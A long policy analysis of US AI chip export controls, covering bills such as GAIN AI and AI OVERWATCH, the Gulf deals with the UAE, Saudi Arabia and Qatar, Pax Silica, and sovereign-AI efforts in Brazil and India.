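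The first step is harder to measure because a model's quality depends on more than computing power. Better training methods get more out of each chip, although American developers can use them too. Chinese developers can also query an American model many times and train their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. Feith wants action against distillation, but chip controls cannot stop it.

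Military use is another argument for restricting chips. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee that selling Nvidia's advanced chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. The January rule is meant to allow sales while keeping the chips from the Chinese military, a balance that CNAS (2026) found "exceedingly difficult to maintain". Once chips are inside China, a buyer can move them, and an American exporter has little means of checking. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, therefore wants to ban all AI chip exports to China, while others would still license older chips.

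Partner countries matter to this argument because Chinese companies can also buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, rent them abroad or obtain them from smugglers. A new data centre in Malaysia adds to America's lead only if Chinese developers do not use it. The November 2026 rule addressed several of these routes. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) called the rule "a positive step".

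### Scarcity at home and the GAIN AI Act

Another argument is that when accelerators are sold out, selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. Even sales of older chips can reduce American supply if making them takes up factory capacity or memory that could have gone into newer ones. Huang's statement that Nvidia had a shortage supports this argument, which would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand.

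The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act was meant to put American buyers first. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, *SA 3714*, 2025). They did not want American customers to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", a phrase quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*.

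A chipmaker applying for an export licence would have had to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", as Mondaq explains. In outline, the company had to:

- announce the planned sale and let American customers buy the chips first;
- fill its outstanding American orders; and
- give the foreign buyer no advantage over American ones.

Suppose a Chinese company agrees to buy 20,000 accelerators. The chipmaker announces the sale, and an American university and two start-ups ask for 3,000 of them. The chipmaker would have to fill those orders first, and could then presumably seek a licence for the other 17,000. BIS could still refuse the licence on security grounds.

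Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers would offer lower prices because they could lose a deal at the last minute. CSIS, another think tank, objects that the bill would restrict even older chips that pose no security threat. That is a fair criticism of a security measure, but the scarcity argument is about supply. If no American buyer wants the older chips, the priority rule mainly delays their sale abroad.

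Deciding which foreign buyers should wait is harder. The bill's first draft put Americans ahead of all of them, including allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. A Japanese hospital would have had to wait for chips that the American export programme was encouraging it to buy. Khawam describes the bill that passed the Senate as covering only China and other countries of concern. That limit makes sense only with the compute-gap argument, because a chip sold to Japan adds to the American shortage as much as one sold to China.

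In October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass the defence bill with GAIN AI included (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The White House opposed the measure because it conflicted with the administration's plans to sell widely and with recent chip deals with China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The House bill had no such provision (Nextgov/FCW, *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025), and negotiators left GAIN AI out of the final law.

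The January 2026 rule keeps part of GAIN AI by requiring sellers to certify that H200 exports to China will not delay American orders. Banks says the rule adopted GAIN AI's "core principles". But it relies on the seller's certification and the 50% cap, and does not give American customers a right to buy the chips.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales led Congress to seek more control over such decisions. Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass argued that elected representatives, "not multinational corporations", should set national policy. Ten days after Trump's announcement, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) endorsed the bill. In July, Senator Jim Banks put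 a different version into the Senate's defence bill, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

| Exports to China and other countries of concern | House committee version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line | Commerce must refuse every licence | Ban for 18 months |
| Less advanced chips, such as the H200 | Commerce gives two committees 30 days' notice, and Congress may block the sale | Commerce certifies to Congress that the sale will not harm US supply, break existing controls or allow unauthorised remote access |

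The House version would also have cancelled existing licences for H200-class chips and frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. To prevent another chip like the H20, it would have barred chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and reached the H200 class, even if they stayed below the limit for the most advanced chips.

The 30-day notice, which Mast's committee borrowed from the law on arms sales, is weaker than it looks. Both chambers have to pass a resolution to block a sale, and the president can veto it. Khawam writes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions on arms sales and none has stopped a sale. Congress influences arms sales mainly through private talks beforehand, because the State Department usually waits while a senior committee member objects. Khawam doubts that this custom would develop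 under an administration hostile to the bill. Sacks had replied "Correct" to a post calling the bill an attack on presidential authority. The notice would bring publicity and some delay, while the outright ban on the most advanced chips would bind the president. Khawam would prefer notice and review even for those chips, because a ban written into law can outlast the reasons for it.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, his committee questioned Huang, whom Nvidia had since rehired as chief executive, about chips that may have reached China. The AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills got further than GAIN AI ever did. By 9 December they were in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within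 days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

McGuire and The Business Times both describe the OVERWATCH Act as banning Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. Neither mentions the 30-day review, so the Act may impose a temporary ban without letting Congress vote on individual H200 sales.

The second bill in the package, the Chip Security Act, would require technical measures against smuggling. The third, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment and would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced type China can still buy. Feith thinks equipment may matter more than finished chips, because China can use it to make its own chips.

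The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let BIS regulate chip rentals directly, whereas the November rule controls exports of chips to data centres that rent them out.

Pressure for controls is likely to continue even if the package fails. MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls* reports that Democrats, who are about to take control of Congress, have called for more oversight of chip exports. In a survey published on 3 December, 57% of Americans favoured strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

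### How they would run an export programme

FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) welcomed the programme as a "strong opportunity" to cement the American lead over China. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* asks for stronger security guarantees and more money for such programmes.

FDD wants the export programme to serve close allies first, naming Israel, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea. It would also favour countries that screen Chinese investment and align with American export controls. It wants companies to disclose any stake of 10% or more held by someone under a foreign adversary's control, or 5% in sensitive fields such as health care. Commerce chose a looser test based on majority control. A data supplier with a 30% Chinese state shareholder could pass that test but would have to disclose the stake under FDD's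 rule. FDD also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set security standards for data centres, their contractors and their communications equipment.

For countries that are not close allies, IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* suggests cloud services run by American companies. The customer gets the computing power while an American company keeps control of the chips. The House version of OVERWATCH uses the same idea to speed up exports. It would exempt a "Trusted United States Person", such as a large cloud company, from some licence requirements outside the restricted countries if the company kept ownership of the chips and met security standards. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that supporters used this to win over Republicans, with a fact sheet saying the bill would speed exports to allies.

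This exemption would depend on a company's security, unlike the November rule's exemption for American companies. Malaysian companies would still need a licence, though the bill directs Commerce to consider extending trusted status to companies from allied countries. Either way, a government that wants to own its chips gets less from the arrangement. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warns that the programme's success may depend on meeting such demands.

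People who hold this view would accept slower sales where enforcement is weak. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Banks and Warren asked Commerce to halt exports of Nvidia chips to China and Southeast Asia after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme. The November licence requirement is a milder version of the halt they requested.

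A licence requirement adds little security if nobody checks what applicants write. CNAS's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) describes BIS as "chronically understaffed and underfunded" and proposes placing intelligence specialists alongside its staff so that BIS can catch diversion before chips leave. Better staffing should also help honest exporters, who would otherwise wait for licences with little benefit to security.

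### Substitution and lost revenue

Critics say that controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei and take money from American companies. Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls on those industries, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. He argued that selling China more chips would "subsidize" that effort. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, made a similar point in January 2026, saying that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better".

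The reply shows that selling chips to China would not make it stop developing its own. Controls could still strengthen that effort, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to put up with Huawei's software and help improve it. Feith's examples also suggest that China could eventually succeed in chips as it did in solar panels. Restricting chips would cause a lasting delay only if China also struggles to get the machines that make them, and some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether those governments cooperate, or whether the United States can force their companies to comply.

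Export restrictions cost Nvidia little revenue while it has other buyers waiting. Feith also questioned whether chip sales are the right measure of success. An accelerator sold to Alibaba earns money for Nvidia once, but Alibaba can use it for years to train models and run a cloud that compete with American ones in third countries. Huang answers that those Chinese models would then at least run best on American chips. Nvidia could gain from these sales even if American model and cloud companies lost.

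## The case for trading chip access for commitments

A government that controls chip exports can also use them to bargain. If a country needs an American licence to import accelerators, US officials can ask for commitments in return, such as inspections, a break with Huawei or investment in the United States. Supporters think export controls and export promotion depend on each other, because the licence requirement gives officials something to grant, and foreign governments have no reason to accept conditions unless they have a real prospect of buying chips.

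In a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sam Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews in the United States, India and the Gulf to describe this approach, which he called a "strategy of leverage". He placed it between keeping AI technology within a small group of allies and spreading it as fast as possible. Its supporters disagree about what to ask for. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted terms that make AI safer, which might require buyers to report AI incidents, guard model weights against theft, check who rents their data centres and keep a register of their chips. Foreign-policy officials might have a much longer list of demands, such as ending military exercises with China, hosting American forces or backing US positions at the United Nations.

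In May 2025, as the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, Winter-Levy and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, again writing for the Carnegie Endowment, considered what might replace it. One option was a separate deal with each government, which they called "bilateral horse-trading". The administration then took roughly this approach in the Gulf.

### How much a buyer will concede

Let *A* be what American chips are worth to a buyer after it has paid for them. Let *B* be the worth of its best alternative, which might be Huawei's chips, rented computing or no AI project at all. Then

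$$\text{largest acceptable concession} = A - B$$

Suppose a country expects a benefit of $10 billion from an American system and $4 billion from a Chinese one. It should accept American terms that cost it up to $6 billion. If Huawei improves its offer until it is worth $8 billion, the limit drops to $2 billion, even though the American chips are as good as before. Some supporters therefore want to make deals soon, before Chinese production grows.

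American officials also have the most bargaining power over the largest projects, which would put the most computing power abroad. Huawei offered Egypt about 2,000 chips, so a ministry that wants a few hundred has a usable alternative to American chips. The Gulf projects need hundreds of thousands, far more than Huawei could easily spare.

The buyer must also believe that the United States would refuse to sell without commitments. Refusal makes sense if the expected harm from the security risks exceeds the American gain from an unconditional sale. A buyer who thinks the gain is greater can wait for better terms, and officials encourage waiting when they argue in public that every lost sale helps Huawei. So the bargaining approach works only if part of the case for restricting chips is true and buyers know that Washington believes it. The government could refuse one buyer at a loss to protect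 its reputation with the others, but it would have to resist its own chipmakers.

The United States loses bargaining power once chips are delivered. Installed chips keep working even if the buyer breaks its promises, although the United States can block the next shipment. Releasing chips in stages therefore protects the United States better than one large delivery, at least until the last stage.

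Winter-Levy identified several practical problems. Officials who overestimate their leverage may lose a deal to China, and those who underestimate it may give away a strategic technology for very little. Negotiation also takes time. Microsoft complained about how long it waited for licences for its partnership with G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials used the delay to portray the United States as arrogant and unreliable. If each country gets a different number of chips, the numbers become what one industry source called a "trustometer", a ranking of how far Washington trusts each government.

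Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI. It mainly criticises the effort to slow China, but its argument also applies to deals with partners, because access to chips will secure fewer concessions if chips matter less to what AI can do. Gulf governments do not seem to think chips matter less, since they were still seeking hundreds of thousands of them in late 2026.

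### Conditions on the chip instead of the country

In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), IFP fellow Tao Burga proposed giving chipmakers easier export terms if they build security features into their products. This way of trading chip access for commitments needs no treaty.

His proposal started from the Diffusion Rule's exception for smaller orders, which let a company in a second-tier country receive about 1,700 H100s a year, worth some $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga worried that a smuggler could set up a shell company within days, for a few thousand dollars, and buy that many. He wanted to lower the limit to 3.2 million TPP in countries with a high risk of diversion:

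$$\frac{3{,}200{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 202 \text{ H100s}$$

The old limit would still apply to chips that BIS had certified as "High Security". To qualify, a chip would have to resist tampering and either let BIS check its location or lose much of its usefulness for forbidden work, such as training advanced models in a restricted country.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

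$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 0.010}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ kilometres}$$

A chip that replies quickly enough to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. The owner can take the chip offline, but BIS would notice that it had stopped replying and could send an inspector. Faking the replies would probably require extracting a secret key from each chip. Burga thought only a state could do this at scale, so he would not use these features to justify sales to China.

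The idea has some advantages over a deal between governments. It puts pressure on Nvidia and AMD, which can redesign a chip, and it lets a small company in Malaysia buy more without waiting for its government to negotiate. BIS can also check a chip's location every month, whereas it may take a decade to find out whether a government has kept an investment promise. BIS set a precedent in 2016, when it exempted companies from some export rules if they encrypted sensitive data to a high standard. Large American cloud providers now advertise that they meet that standard.

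But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese developer could rent a certified accelerator in Johor, and the chip would still correctly report its location. Features that limit how a customer can use a chip would address this better, but some of them need years of research. BIS has also rescinded the rule Burga based his proposal on, though it could attach the same idea to the licence requirement of November 2026, which covers four of the countries he considered risky: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

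### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE made its clearest concession early. According to Winter-Levy, G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment, yet Microsoft was still waiting for licences. American officials had wanted both steps, and G42 would have had little reason to take them if it could have bought American chips freely.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, having pledged in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and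 Oracle to operate. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

The US approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent (ServerNews, *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, 2026). On 10 July 2026 it went much further and let the UAE government and approved companies buy AI chips without a licence. The companies that benefit include G42, Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

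G42 can buy AI chips freely for at least nine months, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *阿聯酋配合美打伊朗 獲AI芯片“綠燈”* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A time limit would preserve some American leverage, because officials could let the arrangement lapse. But G42 plans to become an American company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026), which carries the same Journal story. That may give it another way to get chips, because US chip rules often treat companies with an American ultimate parent more leniently.

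Deliveries are harder to establish. In early December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. If each accelerator needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, those buildings could hold

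$$\frac{200{,}000 \text{ kW}}{2 \text{ kW}} = 100{,}000 \text{ accelerators}$$

The chips covered by G42's 2025 licence would have filled about a third of that space, if each GB300 counts as one accelerator. But finished buildings do not show how many chips are inside.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE, and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The chips already there equal about 6,800 H100s by TPP. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported another deployment in August, by a local company. The UAE has therefore received a substantial number of advanced chips, but probably far fewer than the 500,000 a year in the preliminary agreement.

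### Saudi Arabia

The main Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, using several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The kingdom promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion when he visited Washington that November.

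Commerce then approved up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, the same number as for G42, provided Humain met security and reporting requirements. In October 2026 Humain announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 2 kilowatts each, 84 megawatts is enough for about 42,000 accelerators. That is more than the 2025 approval covered, so Humain or its customer will probably need further licences unless they already have them.

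Humain's expansion is still a plan, and there seems to be no public count of the licensed chips that have reached Saudi Arabia. Humain owns much of its capacity, so Saudi Arabia has more direct control over it than it would as a customer of an American cloud provider. The American customer would use about 60% of the new capacity, but in a data centre that a Saudi state company runs.

### Qatar

Qatar's deal is the newest and has the clearest numbers. The United States promised export authorisations for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November. Two days later, Qatari media reported that the two governments had signed two further documents, on AI and critical minerals, during talks in Washington (The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation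 in AI* (2026)).

| Side | What it gave or promised | What outsiders could verify in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Authorisation for up to 100,000 chips for QAI, Qatar's national AI company | The ceiling and the end date, but no deliveries |
| United States | Authorisation for up to 200,000 chips for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate | The ceiling and the end date; Commerce named no companies or sites |
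| Qatar | Limits on physical and remote access, and checks on customers | The types of requirement, but not the detailed rules or penalties |
| Qatar | An economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States | The promise dates from May 2025, 18 months before the chip deal |
| Both | An agreement and a memorandum on AI, critical minerals and rare earths | The signing |

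At 2 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need about 600 megawatts. The Commerce Department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would be about $67,000 a chip, so the department was probably counting whole servers.

The $1.2 trillion is harder to take at face value, because it is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output. It also covers an economic partnership that includes more than investment. Gulf sovereign funds have invested in the United States for decades because they expect to profit, so some of the promised investment would have come without chip access.

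The security terms are a better test of the bargaining approach, since Qatar would be unlikely to let BIS monitor its data centres for any other reason. Commerce says its earlier deals in the region contain similar requirements. The schedule also helps, because BIS can withhold chips in 2027 or 2028 if it finds a breach. Two-thirds of the chips are for American-operated sites, which leaves QAI with about 48,000 a year if deliveries are spread evenly.

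### What Pax Silica members get

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's timeline, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina among that month's other new signatories.

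Pax Silica members take on few firm obligations. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members, including the UAE and Qatar, signed the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection and proposes five working groups, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds chip* (2026). The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

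The most concrete benefit so far is faster shipping. The State Department wants to spend up to $50 million on a system that certifies where chips and related goods come from, starting with Panama's ports and customs offices (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)).

Membership does not exempt a country from chip licensing. Singapore, a founding member, also signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the next day Commerce announced that advanced chips going there would require a licence. The UAE got its exemption through a separate regulation, and Qatar needed its own deal eight days after signing. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories. Saudi Arabia is not among them, although Humain had held an American approval for a year. Signing may improve a government's standing in Washington,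 but the government still has to negotiate for chips.

Critics nevertheless see Pax Silica as a bloc. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it "an exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. Some Indian commentators have described it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip industry, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), though Pax Silica does not yet have the means to do so. The strongest public opposition has come from the Philippines, a partner country, where tens of thousands of people protested against a planned industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, 2026).

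### Computing power under Gulf monarchies

People who prefer strict controls object to putting so much computing power in the Gulf at all. Winter-Levy summarised their worries that a host government could use its physical access to steal model weights, or seize a data centre if it thought a major breakthrough was near. These critics point out that Saudi agents stole sensitive information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and that several governments in the region nationalised foreign assets in the 1950s. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked whether America wanted the next Manhattan Project under "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship".

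This is less alarming for Qatar than for the UAE. Qatar's deal allows an average of about 143,000 chips a year until the end of 2028. If they are about as powerful as B300s, that annual average is 2.1% of what IFP expected the United States to produce in 2026. The 5-gigawatt Emirati campus could eventually hold 2.5 million chips at 2 kilowatts each.

Defenders can also point to the American operators, who would control the software and could cut off access or delete model weights in a crisis. A government that seized the data centre would get chips that lose value every year and would receive no new ones. That is a strong deterrent as long as each generation of chips is much better than the last. It is a weaker deterrent to quiet theft, which the operator might never notice.

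### Security terms and political favours

When chip access can be traded for almost any concession, it is hard to tell which concession secured it. The Commerce Department justified the UAE's exemption partly by the UAE's help in the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began in February 2026. Hong Kong China News Agency reports that the UAE carried out dozens of air strikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and protected oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. The department also cited trade and the UAE's investments in the United States, according to Freifeld.

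Supporters can reply that this is how the strategy should work, since an ally took serious risks and got something it wanted. But fighting Iran is poor evidence that a country will keep Chinese customers out of its data centres, because the UAE could be a loyal partner against Iran and still want China's business.

President Trump's family also had a financial interest. Four days before his second inauguration, a fund under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family had founded, for $500 million. Tahnoon also controls G42. Trump later reported $263 million of income from selling a share of World Liberty Financial, according to ServerNews.

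Democrats in Congress said the arrangement looked like an illegal pay-to-play scheme. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Commerce's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said the talks had not involved the Trump family or the company's executives. There is no public proof that the investment influenced the decision, and the war is another plausible reason for it. But the same man controlled both the buyer of the chips and the investor, so reasonable doubt remains despite the denials.

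Publishing the terms would help settle such doubts. Commerce calls the Qatari requirements "rigorous", but it did not specify in its announcement how many chips a Chinese customer could use, how often inspectors will visit or what happens after a breach. Officials may have good reasons to keep some details from smugglers, but they could publish the penalties and the number of chips delivered without helping anyone evade the rules.

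### Data centres within range of Iran

The war also showed that data centres are at risk of physical attack. Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and affected a third in Bahrain, and Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, according to other ServerNews reports. Licence conditions on remote access do not protect against drone strikes, and a 5-gigawatt campus is a far larger target than the sites Iran hit.

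The risk has not stopped construction. Khazna finished its first two buildings at the campus after the attacks, and Qatar reached its agreement later the same year. Companies can also keep copies of their models elsewhere, so a strike would destroy hardware and interrupt services without erasing the models.

The attacks do, however, give host governments more leverage. Most of the chips in the Qatari deal and the UAE's preliminary agreement are for American companies, which would lose expensive equipment if Iran struck again. This gives the United States another reason to defend its Gulf partners, and they can use it when they next ask Washington for weapons, protection or more chips.

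## Why partner countries avoid depending on one supplier

Governments that buy AI systems abroad mostly want the best technology they can afford, which for now is usually American. They also worry about how much power the seller will have over them.

Partner countries' first fear is that a supplier will cut them off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European Union sanctions that India does not apply. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A government would find it much harder to go a week without an AI system that runs its tax office.

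Terms can also change after a country has made its plans. Malaysia faced a national limit on chip imports in January 2025, learned in May that the US government would not enforce it, and came under a new licence requirement 18 months later.

Foreign ownership is another concern. A large data centre employs few people once it is built, and if the owner is foreign, most of the profit leaves the country. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in another country. A Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French citizens' data. In Brazil, AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei all support public services, and Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* criticises the government's contracts for not always making clear who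 controls the technology or who can see strategic information.

### Four meanings of sovereign AI

Politicians use "sovereign AI" for several different things, and a country can have one of them without the others.

| What the country wants | What it guards against | Whether an American full-stack package can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Data held in the country | Losing access to records stored abroad | Yes, though US law can still reach data that an American provider controls |
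| Locally owned data centres and chips | An owner who raises prices or stops the service | Yes, but the chips may need a US licence |
| Local models | Poor results in local languages, or a developer who withdraws its model | Sometimes, through the "National Champion" status or the exception for open-weight models |
| Domestic accelerators | A foreign government that blocks supply | Almost never, because few countries make them and the hardware should normally have 51% US content |

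A ministry that wants a different model can leave that layer out of its purchase.

Brazil is working on the first three. Serpro, the federal government's IT company, is negotiating a site in Brasília for a data centre of about 12 megawatts, equipped for AI chips (Queiroz, *Serpro prepara rede nacional de data centers*). That is enough power for 6,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, although Serpro will surely need much of it for ordinary computing. Serpro also plans a national "sovereign AI" platform with MeetKai Brasil. The federal audit court let that contract go ahead on 2 December but is still investigating a complaint (Queiroz, 2026, *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana*).

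### What India buys and what it builds

India has gone further than most countries in combining American technology with its own. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). Indian cloud companies buy most of the programme's chips and rent them to researchers and start-ups, and the state pays part of the bill. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 accelerators at an average of 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. Most were Nvidia's, and nearly all the rest came from other American companies.

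The mission also pays for Indian models. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, received access to 4,096 H100s and in February 2026 presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, trained for Indian languages. A month earlier at Davos, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had said that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could do about 95% of the work. This is plausible for translating forms or answering questions about benefits, but less so for software and research, where the largest models are well ahead.

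American companies are meanwhile building on a much larger scale. In late 2025 Google promised $15 billion for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft $17.5 billion for cloud and AI, and Amazon $35 billion across all its Indian businesses. India's government encouraged them with a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Google's hub alone, with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, could power about 500,000 accelerators, 13 times as many as the IndiaAI scheme had.

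The AI Diffusion Rule would have widened that difference, because India came under its second-tier limit of 790 million TPP. About two weeks after the rule came out, Vaishnaw announced the first 18,693 accelerators for the national scheme, of which 14,376 were H100s or H200s. If all of those had counted as new imports, they would have used

$$\frac{14{,}376 \times 15{,}832}{790{,}000{,}000} \approx 29\%$$

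of the limit. The public programme would therefore have fitted, but every large private Indian project would have competed for the rest. Google and Microsoft could have applied for their own worldwide authorisations.

India responded mainly through diplomacy. In February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a roadmap for American AI infrastructure in India. The limit was dropped in May, before it took effect. In August Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly because India was buying Russian oil. The tariffs were unrelated to chips, but Indian officials almost certainly noticed how quickly a partner's terms might change. Relations then improved, and in February 2026 the two governments promised more trade in AI chips and India signed the Pax Silica declaration.

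India is not among the five countries on the November 2026 list, but the US commerce secretary could add it later.

India has few ways to protect itself against that. Its government has kept Huawei out of 5G networks, so it is unlikely to turn to Huawei's Ascend chips. The chip factory that Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner will use processes several generations too old for a competitive accelerator. In early 2025 Vaishnaw hoped India would have its own AI chip design within three to five years, but a foreign factory would probably have to make the chip with American tools. Models are easier to diversify, and Vaishnaw was willing to host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers. In practice India has chosen to depend on American chips while spreading its risk among many owners, some of them Indian.

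### How the five listed countries responded

None of the five governments on the November list had a ready substitute for American chips, and those whose positions are known chose to study the rule and talk to the US government.

Singapore was the most accommodating. It does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it could help American officials check how companies there use their chips, as Tham (2026) reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. BIS had already inspected Megaspeed's premises there in June 2025. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but most of the chips went straight to buyers elsewhere and only 1% were used in the country. Wong thought Singapore could manage losing that trade and was more concerned about the chips its own companies need. On 17 November, Singapore and the United States agreed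 to work on "trusted access" for Singapore users. Singapore's ministries were also consulting affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

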